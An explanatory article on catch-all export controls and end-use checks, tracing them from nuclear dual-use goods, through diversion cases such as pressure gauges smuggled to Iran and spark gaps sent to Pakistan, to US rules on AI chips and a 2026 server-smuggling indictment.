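# Catch-all export controls and end-use checks, from nuclear dual-use goods to AI chips

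## What do end-use controls cover that a list of forbidden goods does not?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A licence normally covers a named item going to a named buyer. Most of the difficulty lies with dual-use goods rather than arms. Dual-use goods have both civilian and weapons-related or military uses. For example, a vacuum pump might suit a food factory or a uranium enrichment plant, and a processor could run a hospital's software or an army's.

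*Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) traces the problem of dual-use goods to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods at sea into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace. Governments have mostly dealt with the third category by writing lists. A list control requires a licence because the item matches a published specification, whereas an end-use control requires one because of what the buyer will do with the item (the end use) or who will finally operate it (the end user). An end-use control can therefore apply to ordinary, unlisted goods intended for a forbidden purpose. It also covers a change of user or purpose after delivery, even when the item and the country stay the same.

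Evans writes that an export control system assumes a state can define the items, knows whom to keep them from, and can control them. A list of goods helps only with defining the items.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the US system

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a body of 48 governments that agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Seven states began it in London in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test had shown that a buyer could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The group has no secretariat and does not vote on individual sales. By its own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law and decides its own licences. (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civilian nuclear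 sites and publishes the group's documents.)

The NSG keeps two lists. The Trigger List dates from 1978 and names nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plants and other equipment designed specifically for nuclear use. Supplying any of it requires IAEA inspections in the receiving country. The Dual-Use List followed in 1992, after evidence that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought industrial items outside the guidelines and used them to build things on the Trigger List. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts some 65 items in the first version, which took effect in January 1993. The NSG deliberately words its dual-use entries narrowly, to cover only what is "significant" and "controllable". In 2004 it added a catch-all clause for unlisted items, which the next section covers.

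In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, a Congressional Research Service report, says that BIS passes applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments where they have an interest, and that the whole process should take no more than 90 days. The control list has ten categories, and every entry has a classification number. But nearly all American goods fall under the EAR whether or not they are on the list, and BIS can refuse an unlisted item that is going to a military end use or to a known weapons programme. BIS warns exporters that they may need a licence because of the end use or end user even where the destination alone requires none.

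### A pressure gauge on its way to Tehran

A pressure transducer is a gauge that converts gas pressure into an electrical signal. Many ordinary industries use them, as do enrichment plants. Exporters need a licence to send the controlled models from the United States to China and may not send them to Iran at all. Between 2009 and 2011, a Chinese trader named Sihai Cheng nonetheless supplied Iran with gauges made by MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts manufacturer. The court record shows how the gauges passed from hand to hand.

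Seyed Jamili, an Iranian businessman, asked Cheng for gauges on behalf of a Tehran company, Eyvaz Technic, which specified the MKS model it wanted. Cheng approached an employee of the manufacturer's sales subsidiary in Shanghai. *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, a Wisconsin Project account that rests largely on the indictment, says this employee set up two shell companies to pose as the users. Other employees put the names of genuine Chinese firms on internal purchase orders. Head office in Massachusetts, which knew nothing of the scheme, copied this information into its licence applications, and the Commerce Department granted the licences.

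The application was the government's chance to examine the buyer, but it named a fictitious one. The United States had therefore lost track of the gauges before they left Massachusetts.

The Shanghai office took delivery and sold the gauges to Cheng, who traded as Hong Kong Sohi Technology. US rules class such a sale as an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Cheng inspected the goods in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and removed their serial numbers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*. He then had them shipped to Tehran in small batches so that the manufacturer would not notice. This was a re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. Jamili had told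 Cheng that the final user was Kalaye Electric, a company that the US government had already blacklisted for its work on Iran's centrifuges. Diversion is the general term for moving a lawfully exported item to an unauthorised user, place or use.

There seems to be no settled count of the gauges. Cheng admitted to 185 gauges in 2009. At his sentencing, the U.S. Department of Justice cited 1,185 over three years, while ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* puts the total at nearly 2,000. A published photograph shows Iran's then president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, beside MKS gauges at the Natanz enrichment plant.

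A freight forwarder, which books the transport and handles the papers without owning the cargo, can also divert goods. The Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* describes a Finnish manufacturer that agreed in 2011 to sell a frequency converter, a kind of power supply, to an engineering company in Pakistan. Without telling the manufacturer, the Pakistani forwarder asked for the air waybill to name a new consignee (the party due to receive the cargo), a company in Tehran. Customs officers in Dubai impounded the shipment because the documents were inconsistent, which was partly luck, since a more careful forger would have made them match.

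### Goods just under the threshold

The MKS gauges were on the control list, so the company had to apply for a licence. The list did not help in judging whether the application was true, because a gauge's specifications don't show where it will end up.

Most list entries set a threshold, such as a size, strength or accuracy, above which an item counts as sensitive. Goods just below it usually need no licence, even if they would do the job nearly as well or a workshop could upgrade them later. A buyer can therefore often avoid licensing, without lying to an official, by ordering a slightly less capable item.

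The best figures on this come from the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014). The Panel, which monitored sanctions on Iran for the Security Council, examined 30 cases of dual-use goods that governments had intercepted, most of them reportedly for the nuclear programme. Three of the items were on the control lists. The rest fell below the lists' thresholds, and governments stopped them under catch-all provisions about end use or end user. With only the lists, officials would have had no grounds to hold about nine in ten of these shipments. The sample includes only shipments that intelligence services had already picked out, so we cannot use it to estimate how much got through or what share of that was unlisted.

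The Panel could learn little about the eventual users from the shipping papers. It received no papers in eight cases, and in others the consignee was a private individual (eight cases), a trading company (five) or a freight forwarder (three).

Lowering the lists' thresholds enough to catch everything useful would also catch a lot of ordinary trade. Experts told the Panel that the control list covers a relatively small fraction of the valves a large nuclear facility needs, and that some of the unlisted ones resemble valves the petrochemical industry routinely buys. A threshold low enough to stop the nuclear buyer would therefore subject refineries' purchases to licensing too. Evans gives the example of the First World War, when governments kept adding goods to their contraband lists until essentially all trade was contraband.

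End-use controls avoid that drawback, but they require the exporter or the government to find out what the buyer intends. An exporter can compare a data sheet with a list in a few minutes, whereas in the Panel's 30 cases, knowledge of the buyer's intentions came from intelligence.

### A server with AI chips

AI accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, move through a similar chain. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro builds them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. US law can apply even to a server that has never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

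In a hypothetical but ordinary sale, a server manufacturer sells to a distributor in Singapore, the distributor sells to a reseller, and the reseller finds a customer in Malaysia. A freight forwarder flies the server to Kuala Lumpur, an importing company clears it through customs, and a data centre installs it. The manufacturer knows its distributor and may know the reseller. For information about anyone else, it relies on what the next company in the chain chooses to tell it.

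The US government could easily know less than the manufacturer. Until November 2026 a sale to most customers in Malaysia needed no licence on account of the destination, so BIS had no application to read. With the gauges, Washington at least received a false name. (The rule of that month, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.)

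If the importer sells the server to another Malaysian firm, the sale is an in-country transfer. Sending the server on to Shenzhen is a re-export. But the server can also stay in Kuala Lumpur while its operator rents the computing power to a company in China. The chips then never cross another border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The November 2026 rule makes this kind of rental, above a certain scale, an end use that needs a licence.

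### How US rules define a restricted chip

For chips, as for gauges, the controls begin with a list entry, number 3A090 on the US control list. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. A chip can handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

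Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so it takes the place of 2 × MacTOPS:

$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, but it relies on skipping zeros in the data and doesn't count under the rule. The upper tier of the entry, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's is more than three times that. The tier also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, so a designer can't escape the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

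Regulators made that refinement after Nvidia worked around the first version of the entry. That version, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it combined high computing power with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but had a slower link, and lawfully sold them to China. A buyer who orders a valve just under the threshold does the same thing, but Nvidia did it openly, and the rule took a year to change.

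### The chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: BIS introduced its controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip entry, as the Federal Register (2023) records, and widened the controls. The link-speed test went, and with it the opening for the H800.
- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also covered the weights (the learned parameters) of some AI models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
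- December 2025: President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra.
- January 2026: BIS (2026) put the policy into a rule. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. They stayed on the control list, and sellers still needed licences. BIS attached conditions, among them that the Chinese purchaser screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the product.
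- July 2026: more Chinese buyers held licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found deliveries still negligible under scrutiny from both Washington and Beijing.
- August 2026: China admitted its first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences of its own. Most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips apiece, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
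- 17 November 2026: Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. It left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.
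- 19 November 2026: BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and brought in the new end-use control on data centres.

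## How does a catch-all clause work, and why did nuclear suppliers adopt it?

A catch-all control requires a licence for any item, listed or not, when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when the government informs the exporter of one. Supplier governments widely adopted these controls in the 1990s, largely because of what they had let Iraq buy in the 1980s.

### What the United States licensed for Iraq

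In March 1991, just after the Gulf War, the US Commerce Department published a list of the licences it had granted for exports to Iraq since 1985. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* counted 771 approvals on the list, worth more than $1.5 billion and mostly for dual-use goods. The goods actually shipped may have been worth less, since a company need not ship everything on its licence.

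Some buyers made little effort to hide their purposes. In early 1988 Commerce approved machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million for a purchasing agent of Iraq's Scud missile programme, on applications that listed "rocketcases" among the uses. It approved quartz crystals in only ten days for two buyers who had both written that they were for ground radar. It also licensed the sale of $200,000 worth of computers to Al-Qaqaa, Iraq's nuclear weapon design laboratory. In November 1986 the Pentagon warned Commerce in writing that a site called Sa'ad 16 was developing missiles. Commerce granted eight computer licences for the state body behind the site, seven of them after the warning.

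Few specialists outside Commerce saw the applications. An interagency group on nuclear exports, through which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could object, reviewed 24 of the 771 cases, or 3%. The choice of cases looks haphazard. The group saw an application to sell the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission a computer worth $24,390, but did not see one for a computer worth $2.8 million.

The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against proliferation, wrote this analysis to persuade Congress to take licensing away from the Commerce Department. Its counts come from the department's own list and are probably sound. Its suggestions that particular exports helped build particular missiles are weaker, because it inferred them mostly from who the buyers were.

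A catch-all clause would have changed almost none of this, because the goods were on the control list and officials approved the exporters' applications. A catch-all brings more applications to the licensing office, but the same officials still decide them.

### A furnace that needed no licence

Iraq also tried to buy equipment for which Commerce required no licence. In 1989 the Consarc Corporation of New Jersey told Commerce that it wanted to sell Iraq a "skull" furnace, which melts metals such as titanium and zirconium. Iraq said it would use the furnace to make artificial limbs for men wounded in its war with Iran. Consarc warned the department that the furnace could aid a nuclear programme. Commerce replied that the company needed no licence.

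Three more furnaces were to be shipped with the first. US officials later judged that the four together would have given Iraq a better production line for bomb and missile parts than the American weapons laboratories had. In June 1990 someone outside the government told the Pentagon about the sale, and the White House blocked it.

Some of the accessories did need licences, and Commerce granted them. One licence covered machinery for making new crucibles, the vessels that hold the molten metal. One of the main reasons for thinking the furnace harmless had been that its original crucible was unsuited to uranium.

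Consarc knew what its furnace could do but not how Iraq would use it, and Iraq had stated a harmless purpose. Many exporters of unlisted goods are in the same position, so a workable catch-all has to define how much suspicion counts as knowledge and who decides when the exporter can't tell how the goods will be used.

After the war, international inspectors found that Iraq had been working on two undeclared methods of enriching uranium, one using electromagnets and the other centrifuges. Iraq had built much of the equipment itself from imported industrial goods. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats all known cases of diversion from peaceful to military nuclear programmes as failures of export control.

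### From national rules to the suppliers' guidelines

Governments had understood the problem of unlisted goods long before 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, describes an early case from British archives. By 1976 Britain had learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, which are power supplies used in lifts and many other machines. Models with a high enough frequency can also drive enrichment centrifuges. Britain did not control inverter exports at the time. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade conceded that export control, though he disliked the idea, seemed to be "the only practicable way" of stopping a sale. He assumed that his colleagues would refuse a licence only if the inverters could work with centrifuges and were likely to be used with them.

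His assumption amounts to an end-use test. Britain nonetheless required export licences for inverters as a class to block a few sales, and then had to persuade other countries to do the same. It approached five that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that might. The NSG would have been a natural place for this, but its last full meeting had been in 1977. France opposed further meetings, the Carter administration was focused on spent-fuel reprocessing, and Britain was wary of discussing Pakistan in front of the Soviet Union. Stewart finds that controls on dual-use goods spread slowly and unevenly as a result.

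The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) met again in The Hague in March 1991. A working group on dual-use goods held four meetings over nine months, and by February 1992 members had agreed on a list of items to control. The working group's chairman, Carlton Thorne, later denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem. In his view, the war created the support for an early agreement. In its earlier guidelines, the NSG asked members to license only the items on the list.

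Some members went further on their own. The United States already had an end-use rule for nuclear activities, the predecessor of today's section 744.2 of the EAR. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, and in 1991 the Commerce Department wrote regulations that applied the same approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Summary of U.S. Export Controls on Iraq*, a guide to the 2004 rules, sets out the general rule. A company exporting anything subject to the EAR needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item will help someone design, develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction. It also needs one if BIS informs it of such a use.

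In early 1989 the press revealed that a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya. The government tightened its export law several times over the next few years and added a catch-all for unlisted goods. The European Union included one in its first common dual-use regulation, in December 1994. Under Article 4 of the current version, Regulation 2021/821, an exporter who is aware that unlisted goods are for such weapons must tell the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The authority can also act first and inform the exporter of such a use.

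The rule reached the international level in 2004. On 28 April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every state to keep effective export controls, including controls on end users, but does not prescribe a catch-all clause. A month later, at Göteborg in Sweden, the NSG adopted one on a proposal from the European Union, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Nuclear Suppliers Group Meet, Discuss Bush Proposals* (2004). The IAEA published the next revision of the guidelines in February 2005. The revision after that, the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2006), contains the clause, but its covering note does not mention it among the changes, so members had already put it into the 2005 text.

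The wording has not changed since. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), governments undertake to require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a "nuclear explosive activity", meaning work on a bomb or its components. The guidelines also forbid sales of listed items to nuclear plants that escape IAEA inspection, but the catch-all paragraph leaves out such plants. Read literally, it does not cover an unlisted pump for an uninspected enrichment plant unless the government connects the plant with a bomb. Many governments would make that connection, but the text does not oblige them to.

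### Two ways to trigger the rule

The American nuclear clause is broader. Section 744.2, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), applies to any item subject to the EAR unless it is going to one of a set of exempt countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in nuclear explosives or at nuclear sites that the IAEA does not inspect. The clause also covers enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and making plutonium fuel, even where the IAEA inspects.

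BIS can also impose the requirement by telling an exporter that a particular sale, or any sale of certain items to a certain buyer, needs a licence. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give such a notice. If the official gives it by telephone, a signed letter must follow within two working days. BIS can also notify everyone at once by amending the regulations. In its training slides, BIS counts its Entity List, a public register of foreign parties to whom sales need a licence, as this kind of notice.

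An exporter needs a license if it knows that the item *will* be used in a forbidden activity, but BIS can require one if it finds just an "unacceptable risk" of such use. The BIS test is much easier to meet and would have suited the Iraqi furnace case well. An exporter that hears nothing from BIS can't take that as permission, because it must still act on what it knows.

An exporter can "know" something under this rule without being certain of it, as long as it is aware of a high probability that it is so. According to a footnote in BIS's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the rule used to read "know or have reason to know". BIS shortened this to "know" without reducing anyone's responsibilities, because the EAR's definition of knowledge already includes reason to know. The law firm Davis Polk, writing about BIS's guidance for banks, notes that officials can also infer knowledge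 from conscious disregard of the facts or from wilful blindness.

BIS advises companies to comply with this standard by looking for red flags, which are facts about a transaction that suggest an improper use, user or destination. BIS lets an exporter that finds no red flags rely on what the customer says and repeat it in the export documents. If the exporter finds any, it must inquire before it ships.

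A company cannot protect itself by avoiding information about how a customer will use its product. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the product is for. In an enforcement case, BIS would usually count such a policy against the company. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, even if the employee is junior and nobody else knew. Head office may know much less than its staff. MKS's head office, for example, knew nothing of what its employees in Shanghai were doing with the pressure gauges.

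Most of the early red flags on BIS's list could apply to any trade. Between October 2023 and September 2025 BIS added fifteen more, most of them about semiconductors, supercomputers and AI. One is an order for advanced computing items when the seller can't tell who will ultimately own or use them. The end-use controls have also expanded beyond weapons. Under section 744.23 they cover supercomputers and the production of advanced chips, and since November 2026 they have also covered data centres.

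### An order for 300 valves

Suppose an American company makes corrosion-resistant valves slightly too small for the control list. A trading company in Dubai orders 300 of them. The trading company is two years old and has sold only office furniture so far. It offers to pay cash, declines installation, and gives a freight forwarder as the final destination.

The manufacturer checks the valve against the control list and finds no licence requirement there. It looks up the buyer in the public registers of restricted parties and finds nothing. Under list controls alone, the manufacturer could now ship the valve.

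But the order matches at least five of BIS's red flags. The product doesn't fit the buyer's business, the buyer has little track record, it wants to pay cash for something expensive, it has refused a routine service, and a forwarder is unlikely to use valves itself. The manufacturer therefore has to ask who will install the valves and where.

The buyer answers that the valves are for a refinery in Oman. If the refinery confirms the order and can explain why it needs that type of valve, the manufacturer has resolved the flags and may go ahead. It should probably keep the correspondence.

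If the refinery has never heard of the buyer, the red flags remain unresolved. BIS then expects the manufacturer either to drop the sale or to send BIS everything it knows, normally as a licence application, and wait. If it ships anyway and the valves turn up in an enrichment plant, BIS may treat it as having known about the nuclear use. A prosecutor would still need more evidence, because people also lie about orders to dodge tariffs or protect a commission. Knowing that the buyer lied about the refinery doesn't by itself show that the manufacturer knew the valves were for enrichment.

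A more careful buyer might have an accomplice at the refinery who confirms its story, leaving the manufacturer no reason to refuse. But if an intelligence agency has linked the trading company to a centrifuge programme, BIS can tell the manufacturer that the sale needs a licence, whatever the manufacturer believes. Officials reviewing the application would consider, among other things, whether the valves suit the stated use, how much they would matter to a nuclear programme, and whether the buyer has made clandestine purchases or been refused before.

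### After a refusal

When the United States refuses to license an export, the buyer can still try a manufacturer in another country. The NSG addresses this mainly through denial notices. According to the NSG history published by the IAEA, members have notified one another since 1992 when they refuse to license a dual-use export. They have also agreed not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. The second government still makes its own decision, and consultation mainly serves to prevent it from unknowingly approving what another government has refused, perhaps for good reason.

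This should work reasonably well for listed goods. The second manufacturer has to apply for a licence, which gives an official a reason to check for earlier refusals. With unlisted valves, the second manufacturer may see no reason to apply. Its government would have to read the American notice, work out which local companies make something similar, and warn them before one of them ships.

The notice might not arrive, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourages members to share information about catch-all refusals. Co-operation is therefore loosest for the goods that the second government is least likely to notice by itself. When members do share refusals, the effect can build up. Under the guidelines that the IAEA (2011) published for equipment designed for nuclear use, active denial notices from more than one government are a reason for restraint in sensitive nuclear sales to the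 country concerned.

### Vague duties, and who bears them

Exporters can fairly complain that the clause is vague. BIS describes its red flags as illustrations and has no rule on how many are enough to make a case, so an exporter can do everything on the list and still be asked what it should have guessed. The usual reply is that the vagueness is deliberate, because buyers can order goods that fall below a precise threshold, as happened with the goods bound for Iran.

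BIS's guidance eases the problem by letting exporters rely on the customer when nothing looks wrong and pass hard cases to the government. This helps only to a degree, because BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". The European procedure seems easier for exporters, because a company that becomes aware of a forbidden use reports it and the authority decides whether a licence is necessary. A company that only suspects such a use may still be unsure whether it has anything to report.

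The uncertainty matters because the penalties are high. The Congressional Research Service puts the maximum criminal penalty under the 2018 export control law at $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation, and the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Yet cases involving unlisted goods may be harder to prosecute, because the government must first prove what the exporter knew about the use. With listed goods, it can start from the missing licence. In a report to Congress covering 2005, BIS illustrated its nuclear controls with two cases, both involving listed goods. Asher Karni, a South African businessman, received three years in prison for unlawful exports to India and Pakistan, and a California company was fined over oscilloscopes sent to Israel. These examples are consistent with that difference, but two cases are far too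 few to establish a pattern.

The burden probably falls harder on small companies. BIS wants responsible senior officials to evaluate what staff learn about customers, and a company with a dozen employees has nobody to spare for this. The NSG held workshops with industry in 2019 and 2024, partly to hear from smaller firms.

The person most likely to notice a strange order is the one who knows the product, and that person may not work in compliance. In 1989 Iraq asked Struthers, Dunn, a company in Pitman, New Jersey, for time-delay relays that would work at 350,000 feet, supposedly for heavy industry. Ronald Waugaman, who handled the order, told the Wisconsin Project, "when I heard 350,000 feet, I thought missile." He took his doubts to the same Commerce official who had advised Consarc. That was roughly what a catch-all requires of an exporter, but by his account, US officials answered that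 a stated civilian use left no reason to bar the export.

### Uneven rules and unshared intelligence

NSG members apply the clause "in accordance with their domestic licensing practices", which differ. An American exporter is liable for what it had reason to know. EU law bases the exporter's duty on what it is aware of, but lets member states extend that duty to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. A patient buyer can look for the supplier country where the rule is loosest or officials ask the fewest questions.

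Defenders of the clause can point out that Resolution 1540 at least obliges every state to control end users, and that without a common rule, Britain had to canvass eleven governments about a single kind of power supply. Although countries apply the clause unevenly, it has stopped shipments, including most of the 30 bound for Iran that the UN Panel of Experts examined.

The hardest objection to answer is that those interceptions depended on intelligence. A government may know that a trading company is a front but be unwilling to reveal how it knows. Within one country, the informed notice avoids much of this problem. Under section 744.2, BIS tells the exporter that the sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk, and the rule does not require BIS to disclose its evidence.

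Governments choose what information to share with each other. According to the U.S. Department of State, American officials showed NSG members satellite images of Iran's nuclear programme at Göteborg in 2004 and, with British colleagues, briefed them on the A.Q. Khan procurement network. Such briefings give licensing officers an idea of what to look for, but they are less useful for stopping a particular shipment, which requires a buyer's name and a few days' warning.

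A licensing office may not want intelligence even when an agency is willing to share it. In early 1989 the CIA called a special meeting on Iraq for all the US agencies concerned with exports. The Wisconsin Project reports that the Commerce Department refused to attend, saying its "judgment might be contaminated".

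## What does an end-user certificate prove?

A licensing officer who has no intelligence about a buyer works mostly from what the buyer has written, usually an end-user certificate. This is a signed statement, normally a page or two long, that names the buyer, the final user if that is someone else, the goods, their quantity and intended use, and the address where they will be installed. The signatory also promises not to use the goods for weapons and not to pass them on without permission.

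The certificate gives the exporting government a promise it can hold the buyer to, and a record that investigators can later compare with the facts. A false statement is also an offence that prosecutors can charge. But the certificate can't show where the goods are, because the buyer normally signs it before the goods leave the factory.

### Who signs it

On the American form, BIS-711, for example, the purchaser and the final recipient both state whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into a product or resell them. Both sign the form and promise to tell the exporter if their plans change, which matters because a buyer who signed honestly may later get a better offer for the goods.

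Before a member government licenses a listed dual-use item, the NSG similarly asks it to obtain a statement from the end user of how and where the item will be used, and an assurance that the item will not go into a nuclear explosive or a fuel plant that the IAEA does not inspect. For equipment on the Trigger List, the receiving government must itself give formal assurances.

A private end-user statement commits only the company that signed it, and a newly registered company can sign one as easily as an established manufacturer. An endorsed certificate is also stamped, or issued directly, by a ministry in the buyer's country. China's Ministry of Commerce, for instance, issues end-user statements for many licensed American goods worth more than $50,000.

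A ministry's involvement makes it harder to invent a buyer, and it gives the exporting government someone to complain to if the goods go missing. But the official who stamps the form may have checked little more than the company's registration. An endorsement gives even less assurance when the hidden customer is the state itself. Many of Iraq's purchasers in the 1980s were state bodies, so an Iraqi government stamp would have added nothing to their applications.

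Import certificates and delivery verifications provide a little more documentation. Western governments developed them during the Cold War to keep goods from reaching the Soviet bloc through neutral or allied countries. The importer promises its own government that it will import the goods and not re-export them without approval. The government certifies that promise, and the exporter attaches the certificate to its licence application. Once the goods arrive, the importing country's customs service can confirm it by issuing a delivery verification.

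A delivery verification is better evidence than a promise because an official issues it after the goods arrive. But it shows only that the goods entered the country, and the buyer can still send them to another country after collecting the certificate. In 2015 BIS dropped its requirement for both documents for most goods.

### What a false statement costs

US rules forbid false statements to BIS, including those that reach it indirectly, as when an exporter attaches a buyer's certificate to an application. The rules also treat such statements as continuing in effect, so whoever made one must report any important change in the facts, even if the statement was true when made.

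The certificate also protects honest exporters, who may rely on it if they have seen no red flags. Companies therefore have a strong reason to collect the certificate but less reason to check whether it is true.

Punishing the person who signed is harder when that person is abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that US export law continues to apply to foreign resellers. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but to imprison one, the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. The original seller is usually safe from punishment once a distributor has resold the goods, unless the seller knew that the distributor meant to divert them.

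### Two hundred switches for a hospital

A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases a pulse of high-voltage current at a precise moment. Hospitals use it in lithotripters, which break up kidney stones with shock waves, but it can also fire the detonators of a nuclear weapon.

In 2003 Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad, asked Asher Karni, a trader in Cape Town, to find him some. A Commerce Department agent described what followed in an affidavit filed with the criminal complaint. Karni first approached a French sales office of the manufacturer, PerkinElmer, and learned that a sale to Pakistan would need an American licence and an assurance about the use. He told Khan, who pressed him to find another source.

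Karni then ordered 200 spark gaps through a dealer in New Jersey. This time the stated end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto. Hospitals do use spark gaps, and exporters needed no licence to send them to South Africa, so no licensing officer had any reason to look at the order. But even a large hospital would normally want only about half a dozen.

An anonymous informant in South Africa told American agents about the deal before the goods shipped. At the agents' request, PerkinElmer disabled the first batch of 66 and shipped it as normal. Karni forwarded the batch to Pakistan. Agents arrested him at Denver airport on 1 January 2004, when he arrived for a family holiday. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in August 2005 to three years in prison for this and other illegal exports. A grand jury also indicted Khan, but he stayed in Pakistan.

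The false end user would have got the spark gaps through if the informant had kept quiet, but it later helped the prosecution. Karni had asked about Pakistan and learned the rules before placing an order that named a hospital in Soweto as the user, so he could hardly plead ignorance.

### Licences in other companies' names

In the MKS pressure gauge case, the false statements went to the licensing office itself. They were much harder to detect when the Shanghai staff named genuine Chinese firms instead of shell companies. An officer in Washington who looked up one of those firms would have found a real business with an address and a plausible need for gauges.

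Nobody who handled the applications seems to have noticed, and more than a thousand gauges reached Iran. Head office trusted its own sales staff, and the Commerce Department trusted the company, an established American manufacturer with no motive to help Iran.

Sihai Cheng, the trader who sent them on, was beyond the reach of American police while he stayed in China. British police arrested him in London in 2014, and Britain extradited him to the United States. In January 2016 a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison. Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the subsidiary, was also arrested outside China, on a trip to Massachusetts. He had already received 34 months in a related case over licences obtained with false end-user information.

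Seyed Jamili, the Iranian who had placed the orders, never stood trial, and the United States dropped its charges against him that same January in a prisoner exchange with Iran. The middleman therefore received the heaviest sentence, while the company that wanted the gauges had signed nothing that an American court could enforce.

### The Earthmade indictment

Prosecutors say that false end-user papers also helped move AI chips to China. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. He faces three counts over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The account below is the prosecution's, and no court has yet tested it.

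Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others used Earthmade to buy restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China without licences. The group allegedly submitted documents that named permissible end users and destinations. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one transaction, in which Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur by way of Los Angeles. One of his alleged co-conspirators later informed an official in Malaysia that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

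That works out at about $280,000 a server. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The two conspiracy charges carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the smuggling charge up to ten.

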